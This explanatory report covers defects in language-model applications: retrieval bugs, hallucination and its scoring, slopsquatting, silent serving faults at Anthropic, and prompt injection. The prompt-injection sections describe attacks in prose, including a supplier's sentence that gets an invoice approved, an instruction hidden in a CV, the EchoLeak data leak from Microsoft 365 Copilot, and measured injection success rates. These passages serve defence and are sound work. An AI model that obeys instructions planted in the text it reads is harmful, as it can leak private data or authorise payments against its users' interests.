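Shao and colleagues studied defects in applications that combine a language model with a searchable store of documents, and presented the results at ICSE, a software-engineering conference, in May 2025. They inspected more than 500 candidates from GitHub by hand and kept 100 that addressed a real problem and had active users. From over 3,000 issue reports, they confirmed 320 defects by checking that developers had fixed them or by reproducing them. They then examined all 100 applications for similar flaws, which brought the total to 546 defects in 18 patterns. Of the 100 applications, 77 had more than three types of defect.

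Nine of the patterns are listed below, with the share of applications that had each one.

| Pattern | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeding the context limit | 85% | Robby-chatbot put the entire text of uploaded documents into the prompt |
| Missing input validation | 83% | PDF-ChatBot treated a scanned document as an empty file |
| Unclear context in the prompt | 77% | ChatIQ said that an inland city produced seafood |
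| Imprecise retrieval of documents | 45% | ChatDocs returned cooking recipes for a search on climate change, because both mentioned temperature |
| Insufficient history management | 44% | PDF-ChatBot could name a document's author at first, but not later in the conversation |
| Unnecessary output | 36% | LLMChat, asked who wrote the Harry Potter series, added long paragraphs about the plot |
| Incompatible output format | 26% | h2oGPT received a record that its finance module couldn't decode |
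| Too few restrictions in the prompt | 14% | RealChar, which plays fictional characters, admitted to being a language model |
| Poor error handling | 10% | DB-GPT answered a failed database query with a generic error message |

The remaining patterns concern how applications store documents, manage memory and timing, and protect users' data. For some of these patterns, the counts include only the applications that the pattern could affect. Of the 19 applications that ran commands on the computer, 10 could violate users' privacy. One, AutoGPT, let the model read and change every file in a shared workspace without checking which user had made the request.

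These percentages don't show how often users received a bad reply. An application with no input validation counts towards the 83 percent even if nearly all its users upload clean text. To measure the effect of one defect, the researchers showed 50 volunteers a sample of Robby-chatbot's answers. The volunteers were dissatisfied with about 63 percent of them.

To separate integration defects from flaws in the model, Shao and colleagues counted a failure as an integration failure if it could be reduced by changing how the parts of the product work together, for instance by sending the model different data. They excluded failures that could be reduced only by retraining the model or repairing someone else's software library.

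The researchers applied this test to ChatIQ, a chatbot for the workplace messaging service Slack. It invented answers about the local food of certain cities, which a connection to a search engine could have improved. In another case, a user uploaded an email inviting people to discuss a work plan, then asked about the meeting. ChatIQ found the right email, but said the meeting would also cover an annual gathering and a new training plan for employees, neither of which the email mentioned. The researchers blamed the prompt because they expected fewer such errors if it told the model to answer precisely from the file.

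That test is useful to a developer, who can change a prompt but usually can't retrain the model, but it is less useful for finding the cause. The model invented the training plan, and a different model might have answered correctly from the same prompt. Since better instructions will reduce almost any kind of fabrication to some degree, the 77 percent figure for unclear context probably includes many failures that the model partly caused.

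Better integration could fix only some of the faulty queries produced by DB-GPT, which turns plain-language questions into database queries. In a test of 1,534 requests, 24 percent of the resulting queries contained syntax errors. Simple rules, or a second attempt with the error message in the prompt, could repair 26.9 percent of the faulty queries.

The study covers the applications as of May 22, 2024, and some of its figures are probably out of date. One application, Quivr, sent the whole conversation to the model each time and exceeded a limit of 4,096 tokens after three or four exchanges. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon accepts 1 million tokens, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Applications should therefore exceed the limit less often now, but a larger context window doesn't help an application that can't read a scanned page.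 The 255 agent bugs that Chen and colleagues collected in 2026 are more recent, but they come from only four projects and can't be used to update these shares.

### Why models fabricate answers

A fabricated answer is a fluent statement with no basis in fact or in the material supplied. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, though his birthday is in autumn.

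The paper traces the problem to both main stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. The paper proves that the model would produce errors even if that text contained only true statements.

The proof compares writing statements with judging whether they are true. It uses a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model assigns a probability to every statement, so it can be used to classify them. A statement is classified as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.

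Both kinds of mistake on this test lead to errors in writing. When the model judges an error to be true, it has given that error a substantial probability and will sometimes write it. When it judges a true statement to be false, it has given that statement too little probability, and most of the missing probability has gone to errors. Adding the two together gives the paper's result:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (share of statements misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ

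Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text as a whole. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes δ small. For birthdays |V|/|E| is also small, because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. If a birthday never appeared in training, the model cannot recognise the correct date, so it does little better than guessing. It misjudges nearly half the statements, and its error rate in writing approaches 100 percent.

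By the same reasoning, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get roughly 20 percent or more of birthday facts wrong. When many facts appear only once, many others probably never appear at all.

Even so, fabrication is not inevitable in a finished product. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would imitate human text poorly. The second stage, post-training, is meant to turn a model that imitates text into a useful assistant, and could teach it to decline to answer when it is unsure.

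Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing when unsure because of how evaluations are scored. Most evaluations give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns an average of 0.1 points, while declining earns zero. Tuning a model to do well on such tests therefore encourages guessing. If a wrong answer instead lost one point, guessing would raise the average score only when the model had a better than even chance of being right. They ask developers to change the scoring of the main evaluations, since a few extra tests for fabrication won't outweigh all the others.

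Human preferences may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people who rate replies for training often prefer a confident answer to a hesitant one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can be free of fabrication on every possible input, as well as evidence that models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. These findings are compatible, because a model could fabricate far less often than today's models do and still fail on some inputs.

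A model can also make mistakes when the prompt contains all the information it needs. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time, though there is only one. The invoice product could similarly get an amount wrong even when it is printed clearly on the page.

### What the "hallucination rate" measures

Artificial Analysis regularly publishes measurements of fabrication. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the firm's test, which originally had 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Each question has one short answer. The model can't search the web, and the prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident. A second model marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. On a question about the heating value of a type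 of coke, the correct answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't fully correct:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it can't give the right one, so the calculation excludes correct answers. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its hallucination rate is 20 out of 40, or 50 percent, although only 20 percent of its responses were false.

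In October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

A second figure, the net score, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58 percent right and had a net score of 54, so about 4 percent of all its responses were wrong. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the current ranking in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gave more correct answers than Carbon but also more wrong ones. It got 79 percent right and had a net score of 67, so about 12 percent of its responses were wrong, which is more than half of the questions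 it couldn't answer correctly.

Which model is better depends on the product. A research assistant whose users check everything may benefit from Fable's wider knowledge. The invoice product would do better with a model that declines when it is unsure, if somebody handles the invoices it declines. But a low hallucination rate isn't enough by itself, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8 percent.

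The differences between companies suggest that guessing depends heavily on training choices, not only on how much a model knows. Settings also matter. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4 percent with medium reasoning effort and 11 percent with high effort. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92 to 51 percent on an older set of questions with the release of GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, its successor guessed more often, although OpenAI's researchers had explained the incentive to guess a year before.

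These rates don't predict how often a product will mislead its users. The questions are deliberately hard, and a product with web search can look up facts that the model doesn't know. Comparing rates over time also requires care, because the October version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy and corrected ambiguous ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

### When people act on false output

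Unchecked AI output has often reached the courts. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) cites a public tracker that had counted 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. One court imposed sanctions of more than $110,000 on lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. A fabricated citation has the correct form, with party names, a court and a year, so only someone who looks up the case will find that it doesn't exist.

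Programmers face a similar risk with packages, which are ready-made code that they install by name from a public registry, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model writing a program may name a package that doesn't exist. Usually the installation fails and the programmer loses a little time. But if someone has published harmful code under that name, the programmer may install it. Publishing harmful code under such a name is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

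Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often this happens by giving five models about 40,000 programming questions each in April 2026. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the package names they mentioned were invented. An earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues used the same questions and found averages of 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open-source ones in 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model Churilov tested, had a rate of 4.8 percent, within the range of the commercial models. The lowest rate for any model was about the same in both studies.

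The choice of denominator also affects how the models rank. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented names among the packages it mentioned, but the lowest share of replies containing an invented name, at 2.2 percent, because it gave no usable code for 31.5 percent of the questions.

Churilov also had to correct the test oracle. Earlier versions of the paper compared names with a saved list of packages that was out of date by the time the models ran. They also counted some correct code as wrong, because the name a program uses for a package can differ from its name in the registry. Checking the live registries lowered every model's rate by about a fifth, and the number of names that all five models invented fell from 127 to 104.

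Those shared names are the most worrying, because one harmful package could reach the users of several companies' models. So far, people seem to register invented names rarely. Churilov's list of invented names was accidentally public for six months, and about 1 percent of them became real packages in that time, the same share as for unpublished names. But at least 23 names that the models suggested had previously belonged to malicious packages that the registries had removed, and someone registered another suggested name with malicious code after the experiment.

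The obvious defence is to check that a package exists before installing it. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring the model as it writes, so that it can't produce a nonexistent name. This is format enforcement with the registry as the list of permitted values, and it has the same weakness as the invoice check, because a name can be on the list and still be the wrong one. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) found that half of the names its detector flagged already existed on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Churilov's method would not count these as invented names, because the packages existed before the model named them.

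Raj and Sahu therefore added a second check, a classifier that judges a package by its name and registry record. A programmer can do a similar check by hand, using the project's own documentation to confirm which package to install.

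## Why can text that the product reads change what it does?

The invoice product's prompt combines the maker's instructions with the text of an invoice, which somebody outside the company wrote. If a supplier adds a sentence asking for approval, the model may approve the invoice, and no format check would catch the problem. This is called prompt injection, where the model follows text that the product should have treated as data.

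This can happen even when the application code runs exactly as its programmers wrote it. Post-training teaches models to follow instructions in a prompt, and the supplier's sentence is an instruction in the prompt. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* describes a recruiting tool that uses a model to check whether each CV meets the job's requirements. A candidate who hides an instruction in a CV might get an interview without meeting any of them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the candidate never uses the tool and only writes something that it will read.

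David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, published the article in December 2025. He partly blames developers, who join their own instructions to untrusted text and then treat the model's reply "as if there were a robust boundary" between the two. The defect therefore lies partly in the trained model, which can't reliably tell whose instructions to follow, and partly in the application code that acts on the reply.

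### Why the database remedy doesn't carry over

Web developers have dealt with a similar flaw, called SQL injection, for nearly 30 years. Many websites keep their records in a database and retrieve them with commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a site has a search box for customers' names, and its code pastes whatever a visitor types into a command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the command, and may be able to read or alter the whole database.

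The remedy is a parameterised query. The programmer writes the command in advance, with a placeholder for the name, and the code sends the name to the database separately. The database can then only look for a customer with that name, whatever the visitor types. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, according to David C, and are now rare on websites because developers adopted better defaults after a decade of break-ins.

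A prompt has no equivalent of the placeholder. The system prompt, the user's question and the invoice all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers can put markers around the invoice and tell the model that everything between them is data. This makes attacks harder, but the markers are only more text, and nothing outside the model enforces them. Developers can also train a model to rank the maker's instructions above everything else, but nothing outside the model enforces that ranking either. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to stop it.

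Checking the input works well when legitimate input has a narrow form. *CWE-1427*, an entry in the public catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the US nonprofit MITRE, gives the example of an application that takes two catalogue numbers and asks a model to explain the difference between the entries. One line of code that rejects anything except a catalogue number solves the problem. MITRE rates cleaning up user input as a highly effective defence. That seems right for catalogue numbers but far too optimistic for invoices or emails, which can legitimately contain almost any sentence. Filtering out known attack phrases doesn't help much either, because an attacker can rephrase them.

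David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", an older term for a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them. Because a language model is "inherently confusable", programmers can't repair it as they would an ordinary confused deputy, so the sensible course is to limit the damage it can do. An online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista produced a simple rule that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing.

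Under this rule, the model that reads invoices couldn't order payments, because a supplier can't order them. It could extract the date and amount, and ordinary code would compare them with the company's purchase order before paying. The supplier's sentence might still cause extraction errors, but the comparison would catch a wrong amount. Some products can't work within such limits, and David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for them if their owners can't accept the remaining risk.

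### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an organisation's emails, chats and documents. In January 2025, the security firm Aim Security reported a flaw in it, now known as EchoLeak. Copilot could read text from an outsider alongside the organisation's private data, and the model could follow instructions in the outsider's text.

An attacker could have used the flaw to make Copilot send out private information without the user clicking on anything. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) lists chat histories and documents among the data at risk and rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Field Effect reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. In its June advisory, Microsoft called the flaw "AI command injection", according to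 SecurityWeek.

Willison (2025) had already seen the same pattern in a dozen other products. He calls the combination that makes it possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from attackers, and a way to send information out. A designer can check for this combination before anyone runs the model, and a product that lacks any one of the three can't leak data in this way. But an assistant that reads a user's mail, searches the company's files and sends replies needs all three to be useful.

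Microsoft could close the route the researchers found, but no patch to the surrounding software enforces a boundary between instructions and data inside the model. Testers of such a product still have to look for other routes after the fix.

### What a security test can report

A programmer who has fixed an SQL injection flaw can inspect the code and confirm that every command now uses a parameterised query. For prompt injection, testers have to attack the product and count how often the attacks succeed. Each attempt is usually easy to judge, because testers can check whether the private file left the company. But nobody can list all the texts an attacker might write. If testers save the attack that exposed a flaw and run it again after the fix, a pass shows only that this text no longer works.

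MITRE advises testers to repeat each test several times, and to test again whenever the model changes. In November 2026, CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security response centre, listed a flaw in Kiro Web, a coding product from Amazon Web Services. The flaw arose only when the product's agents ran certain models, such as DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, and it might have let an outsider run commands in a customer's development environment. Amazon has fixed the flaw, but a test with a different model could have missed it.

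Some of the best recent results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which covers the tests the company ran before releasing the model in July. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the main figures. Attacks on the model when it was used as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external test of indirect prompt injection.

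The Decoder's headline goes further than the evidence. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Real attackers also look for whatever the testers missed, so their attacks aren't a random sample. The 2.0 percent in Gray Swan's test shows that some attacks still worked outside the browser scenarios. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and the new figures are consistent with that.

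Results also vary with the setting and the number of attempts. The technology news site VentureBeat compared two tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 percent of the time. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly succeed. The 78.6 percent figure suggests that attacks never worked in some test scenarios and worked within a few attempts in others, so the average doesn't describe any one scenario well.

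Safeguards around the model, such as filters that look for attacks, lower the rate by very different amounts. The figures below come from Anthropic for Opus 4.5 and from VentureBeat's articles on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. They measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the three models.

| Model and test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 in a browser, share of attacks that worked when the attacker had 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
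| Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface, success by the 200th attempt | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 writing code, success on a single attempt | 7.03% | 2.09% |

Anthropic also tested Opus 4.5 with an older set of safeguards, which had lowered the share of attacks that worked only from 8.0 to 7.6 percent. With the newer set, 1.4 percent of attacks still worked.

A low success rate for attacks is less reassuring than a low rate of accidental faults, because an attacker can keep trying until something works and then use it on other customers of the same product. The people deciding on a release therefore need to know how many attempts the testers had, whether they could adapt their attacks after each failure, and what a successful attack would let an attacker do. A 2 percent success rate might be acceptable for a tool that summarises public web pages but intolerable for one that pays invoices.

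### Where prompt injection fits among known weaknesses

David C notes that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for developers, ranks prompt injection first among the attacks to consider when building applications on language models. MITRE's catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), instead classifies the underlying mistakes that make attacks possible. Companies use its numbers to label the public records of individual flaws in their products.

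The catalogue has separate entries for a model's input and output. CWE-1427, added in November 2024, covers prompts built in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish the developer's instructions from outside input. MITRE classes it as a kind of command injection, in which outside input alters a command. Companies may use the entry to label real flaws, as GitLab did for one that let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue, a record in its project-tracking software (GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists the affected and fixed versions).

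MITRE's *CWE-1426* covers products that use a model's output without checking it. An invoice product that pays whatever amount it receives from the model makes this mistake. MITRE published the entry quickly in July 2024, planning to expand it later, and discourages companies from using it as a label. MITRE directs most prompt injection cases to the older entry for command injection, and cases where a program runs the model's output as code to the entry for code injection.

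MITRE accepts the database comparison more readily than David C does. It says many reported cases of prompt injection look like ordinary injection flaws in which the harmful input arrives through a model. It likens them to second-order SQL injection, in which a website stores an attacker's text and later pastes it into a command, wrongly trusting it because it came from the site's own records.

Both comparisons are useful, but for different parts of the product. When code displays a model's reply on a web page, a programmer can prevent the browser from running any commands in it, just as with text from a stranger. MITRE is right that failing to do so is a familiar mistake with a known repair. David C's warning applies when the model has been misled into a valid action, such as approving an invoice, because the repair does not prevent that.

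Companies label similar flaws differently. Microsoft filed EchoLeak under CWE-74, the general entry for injection, according to the flaw's record in GCVE, a public vulnerability database. Amazon gave the Kiro flaw two labels, CWE-1427 and the entry for injecting commands into an operating system. Under MITRE's guidance, indirect prompt injection, the kind behind EchoLeak, may need a label other than CWE-1427 if the real mistake was trusting a third party's text. A count of prompt injection flaws based on one CWE number will therefore miss some of them.

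By April 2026, MITRE had gathered the weaknesses most relevant to AI products into one list, *CWE VIEW*. Only four of its 17 entries are specific to AI. They cover prompts, model output, inputs altered to fool a recognition system, and settings that make a model produce "an unacceptably high rate" of wrong or unexpected output. The other 13 are general software weaknesses, such as missing permission checks and programs that run with more privileges than they need. MITRE adds that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities are caused by common weaknesses like these.

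### 529 vulnerabilities in the language-model supply chain

*SoK* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the best count of these root causes. They analysed 529 vulnerabilities reported between January 2023 and October 2024 in 75 projects that developers use to train, run and build on language models. Two researchers labelled the reports by hand, and a third settled disagreements.

| Root cause | Vulnerabilities | Share |
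|---|---|---|
| Poor control of files, memory and other resources | 242 | 45.7% |
| Injection | 133 | 25.1% |
| Faulty access control | 65 | 12.3% |
| Mistakes in calculation or error handling | 14 | 2.6% |
| Other | 75 | 14.2% |

The largest group, with 130 cases, was path traversal, in which a program accepts a file location from outside and follows it to a folder that should be off limits. Web developers have been making this mistake for decades. The access-control flaws were just as familiar. In Lunary, a tool for managing AI applications, people removed from an organisation could still edit its prompts because their old credentials still worked.

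Only 28 of the 133 injection flaws involved untrusted model output, about 5 percent of the whole collection. In one, a component of the widely used toolkit LangChain ran database queries that a model had written, so an attacker who misled the model could read, change or delete data. Parameterised queries alone wouldn't have solved this, because they rely on a programmer to write the command in advance, and here the model wrote it. A database account with permission only to read the necessary records would have limited the damage.

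In 27 cases, programs loaded saved data without making sure it was safe. This weakness has long existed in conventional software, but in AI software the saved data may be a downloaded model, and some model formats can contain code that runs when a program opens the file. Wang and colleagues point out that security tools can trace untrusted text from a web form through a program, but have trouble with models because the files can come from so many places.

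The root causes in this collection are overwhelmingly conventional, but 5 percent is a poor estimate of how much prompt injection matters now. The study covers publicly available software, not hosted products like Copilot, and deliberately focuses on the software around the models rather than attacks on the models themselves. Of the 597 candidates left after filtering, 397 came from huntr, a platform that rewards people for reporting flaws in AI software, so the mix partly reflects what those people chose to look for. The collection also ends in October 2024, and agents with access to email, files and payments have since given attackers more to gain. Labelling adds further uncertainty, since Wang and colleagues put 28 flaws under CWE-1426, whereas GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists only three records that use it.

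Some repairs failed even for the conventional flaws. Of the 529 vulnerabilities, 300 had a fix, and 24 of those fixes failed, leading to 34 further vulnerabilities. Path traversal accounted for nearly half of the flaws involved. Another failed fix was in LlamaIndex, a toolkit for connecting models to data, which ran Python code that a model had written in response to a user's prompt. The developers' first patch rejected code containing certain patterns, but researchers then found that an attack could work without those patterns. Running the generated code in a sandbox, an environment with no access to the rest of the server, would have limited the harm without requiring the developers to predict what an attacker might write.

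## How can a service give worse answers without reporting an error?

The same model can give a right or wrong answer depending on the software that runs it. Google's Gemma 3 model was asked for the total cost of two sandwiches at $7.50 each, two bags of chips at $1.50 each and two cookies at $1.00 each, plus a 20 percent delivery fee and a $5 tip. On Hugging Face's Transformers library, it gave the correct total of $29. On vLLM, a popular serving program, it added up the food as $15 + $15 + $15 and arrived at $100.

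*EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a silent error. In one case, vLLM misapplied a technique that limits some parts of the model to the most recent stretch of text. The mistake cut Gemma 3's accuracy on a common-sense reasoning test by nearly 30 percent without causing an error or warning, and developers spent months misdiagnosing it.

A serving system reports an error when a program crashes, a request takes too long or a reply fails to arrive. Wrong arithmetic inside the model may cause none of these, because the system can still pick a token using the wrong probabilities and move on to the next. The user then gets a complete, readable reply, and the operators' monitoring counts the request as successful.

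Companies can often fix visible errors within minutes. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), a status notice from November 27, announced elevated errors at 10:34 UTC and a fix at 10:40. "Degraded" can also mean worse answers, and status notices don't always make clear which problem customers have. When OpenAI opened the incident *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) on October 27, it wrote only that it was investigating "a potential issue". A fault that lowers quality without causing errors can last much longer, as one at Anthropic did for a month in 2025.

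### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) is an unusually detailed account of such faults. The company runs its Claude models on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and offers them directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. It wants the answers to be equally good everywhere, so its engineers have to check each change to the serving system on every kind of chip. Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, called keeping the models equivalent across the three kinds of chip "a whole other level" of difficulty, according to InfoQ (2025).

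Users began to complain about Claude's answers in early August 2025. At first, Anthropic couldn't tell these complaints from normal variation in feedback. The complaints became more frequent, and in late August the company opened an investigation, in which engineers found three bugs.

| Bug | Models | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Sonnet 4 | From August 5; first fix on September 4 | Some requests went to the wrong kind of server |
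| Output corruption | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | August 25 to 28 for Opus, to September 2 for Sonnet | Highly unlikely tokens appeared in replies |
| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From late August; rollbacks from September 4 | The likeliest token sometimes went missing |

The misrouting bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming context window of 1 million tokens. At first it affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread work across its servers sent many more short prompts to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic doesn't explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers.

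The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up messages would probably go to the same server as the first. If the system had misrouted 0.8 percent of requests at random, a person who sent 100 messages would have had about one poor reply. With sticky routing, some users got a series of poor replies while others saw nothing wrong. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Misrouting was much rarer on the cloud services, peaking at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004 percent on Google's.

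The output corruption began on August 25, when Anthropic released a faulty configuration to its servers with TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to a token that rarely belonged in the context. Someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and a programmer might receive code with an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

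In its first public notice, Anthropic mentioned only the Opus models and said the problem with Opus 4.1 had lasted 56.5 hours. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, thought the notice worth recording because complaints that a model has become worse often prove unfounded. Engineers therefore had a reason to discount the early complaints, even though these were correct.

### How the likeliest token disappeared

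The compiler fault went back to December 2024. Anthropic's engineers had noticed that Claude sometimes dropped the most probable token on TPUs when the temperature was zero. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into sampling, and at zero the system should always choose the most probable token. The engineers added a workaround for that case.

The cause was a mismatch in rounding. Claude computes its next-token probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format that saves time and memory but keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Between 0.25 and 0.5, neighbouring bf16 values are 1/512 apart, or about 0.002. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.4010 and another 0.4005. The first is larger in 32-bit arithmetic, but both round to 0.400390625 in bf16, so the two tokens tie.

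The part of the TPU that does these calculations is built for 32-bit numbers, so Google's compiler for the chip, XLA, can speed up a program by carrying out some of its 16-bit operations in 32 bits. A setting that allows this is on by default. As a result, two operations that should have agreed on the most likely token could be using different numbers. In a simplified case, one operation finds the highest probability in 32 bits, 0.4010, and a second keeps only tokens with at least that probability. If the second operation reads the probabilities in bf16, the two most likely tokens both have a value of about 0.4004, so it discards them and the system has to continue with a less likely token.

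In August 2025, the engineers reproduced the mismatch in a small test program and learned that the compiler's setting allowed it. They rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch. Because they believed this fixed the root cause, they also removed the December workaround. Anthropic gives both August 25 and August 26 as the date of this release. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes a status notice that also dates the trouble from August 26.

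Removing the workaround exposed a different bug, which it had inadvertently hidden for eight months. Before sampling a token, Claude's serving system narrows the choice to the most probable ones, typically those that together account for 99 or 99.9 percent of the probability. Each model is spread over tens of chips or more, so sorting all the probabilities means moving data between chips. Anthropic therefore used an operation called approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens quickly but may make small mistakes among the least probable of them, which shouldn't affect quality. But for certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together) and certain model configurations, the operation returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most probable token.

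The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether the engineers were using debugging tools. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic reversed the release for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12, after users had reported problems that fitted the bug. It also reversed the release for Sonnet 4, although it never reproduced the fault there. The engineers then found that an exact search was no longer as slow as before, so they replaced the approximate search with it and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

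A routing error, a bad configuration and a compiler bug could each occur in ordinary software. The oracle problem made them harder to notice in Claude's replies.

### Why the checks passed

All three bugs got through the checks Anthropic already had in place. The company ran benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), safety evaluations and performance measurements on its changes. Engineers also tried the model by hand, and the company released each change to a small group first (a canary release).

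According to Anthropic, one reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. For example, if the most likely token after "The capital of France is" were missing, the model might write "the" and continue with "city of Paris". A test that checks only the final answer would pass.

The small share of affected requests made detection even harder. Suppose a healthy service solves 80 percent of test tasks, but only 40 percent when a request is misrouted. If 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted, the overall score falls from 80 to about 79.7 percent. Nobody would notice that drop on a test of 1,000 tasks, where chance alone typically moves the score by more than a percentage point. With 16 percent misrouted, the score would fall to 73.6 percent, which is easy to see unless the test requests go straight to a correctly configured server instead of taking the same route as customers' requests.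 Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations and promised to run evaluations continuously on the live service.

The complaints were also hard to interpret because each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so together they looked like random decline. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the routine change it had made that day. Its privacy rules also limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. The rules protect customers, but they kept engineers from seeing the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs.

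Bugs in the application code can lead to equally vague complaints, as happened with the caching bug that Anthropic fixed in April 2026. That bug did not affect programmers who called the models directly, whereas the faults of August 2025 affected them too. Comparing reports from these programmers with reports from the application's users is therefore a useful early step in finding the source of a decline.

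### Different answers with sampling switched off

In its 2025 account, Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Server load can still unintentionally change what a model writes, though this usually doesn't make the answer worse.

Developers who want repeatable replies set the temperature to zero. The same prompt should then always give the same reply, but it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) traces most of this variation to changes in the number of requests a server handles together.

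Because computers round numbers, the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, 1,234 rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects their results, and a language model adds enormous quantities of numbers for each token.

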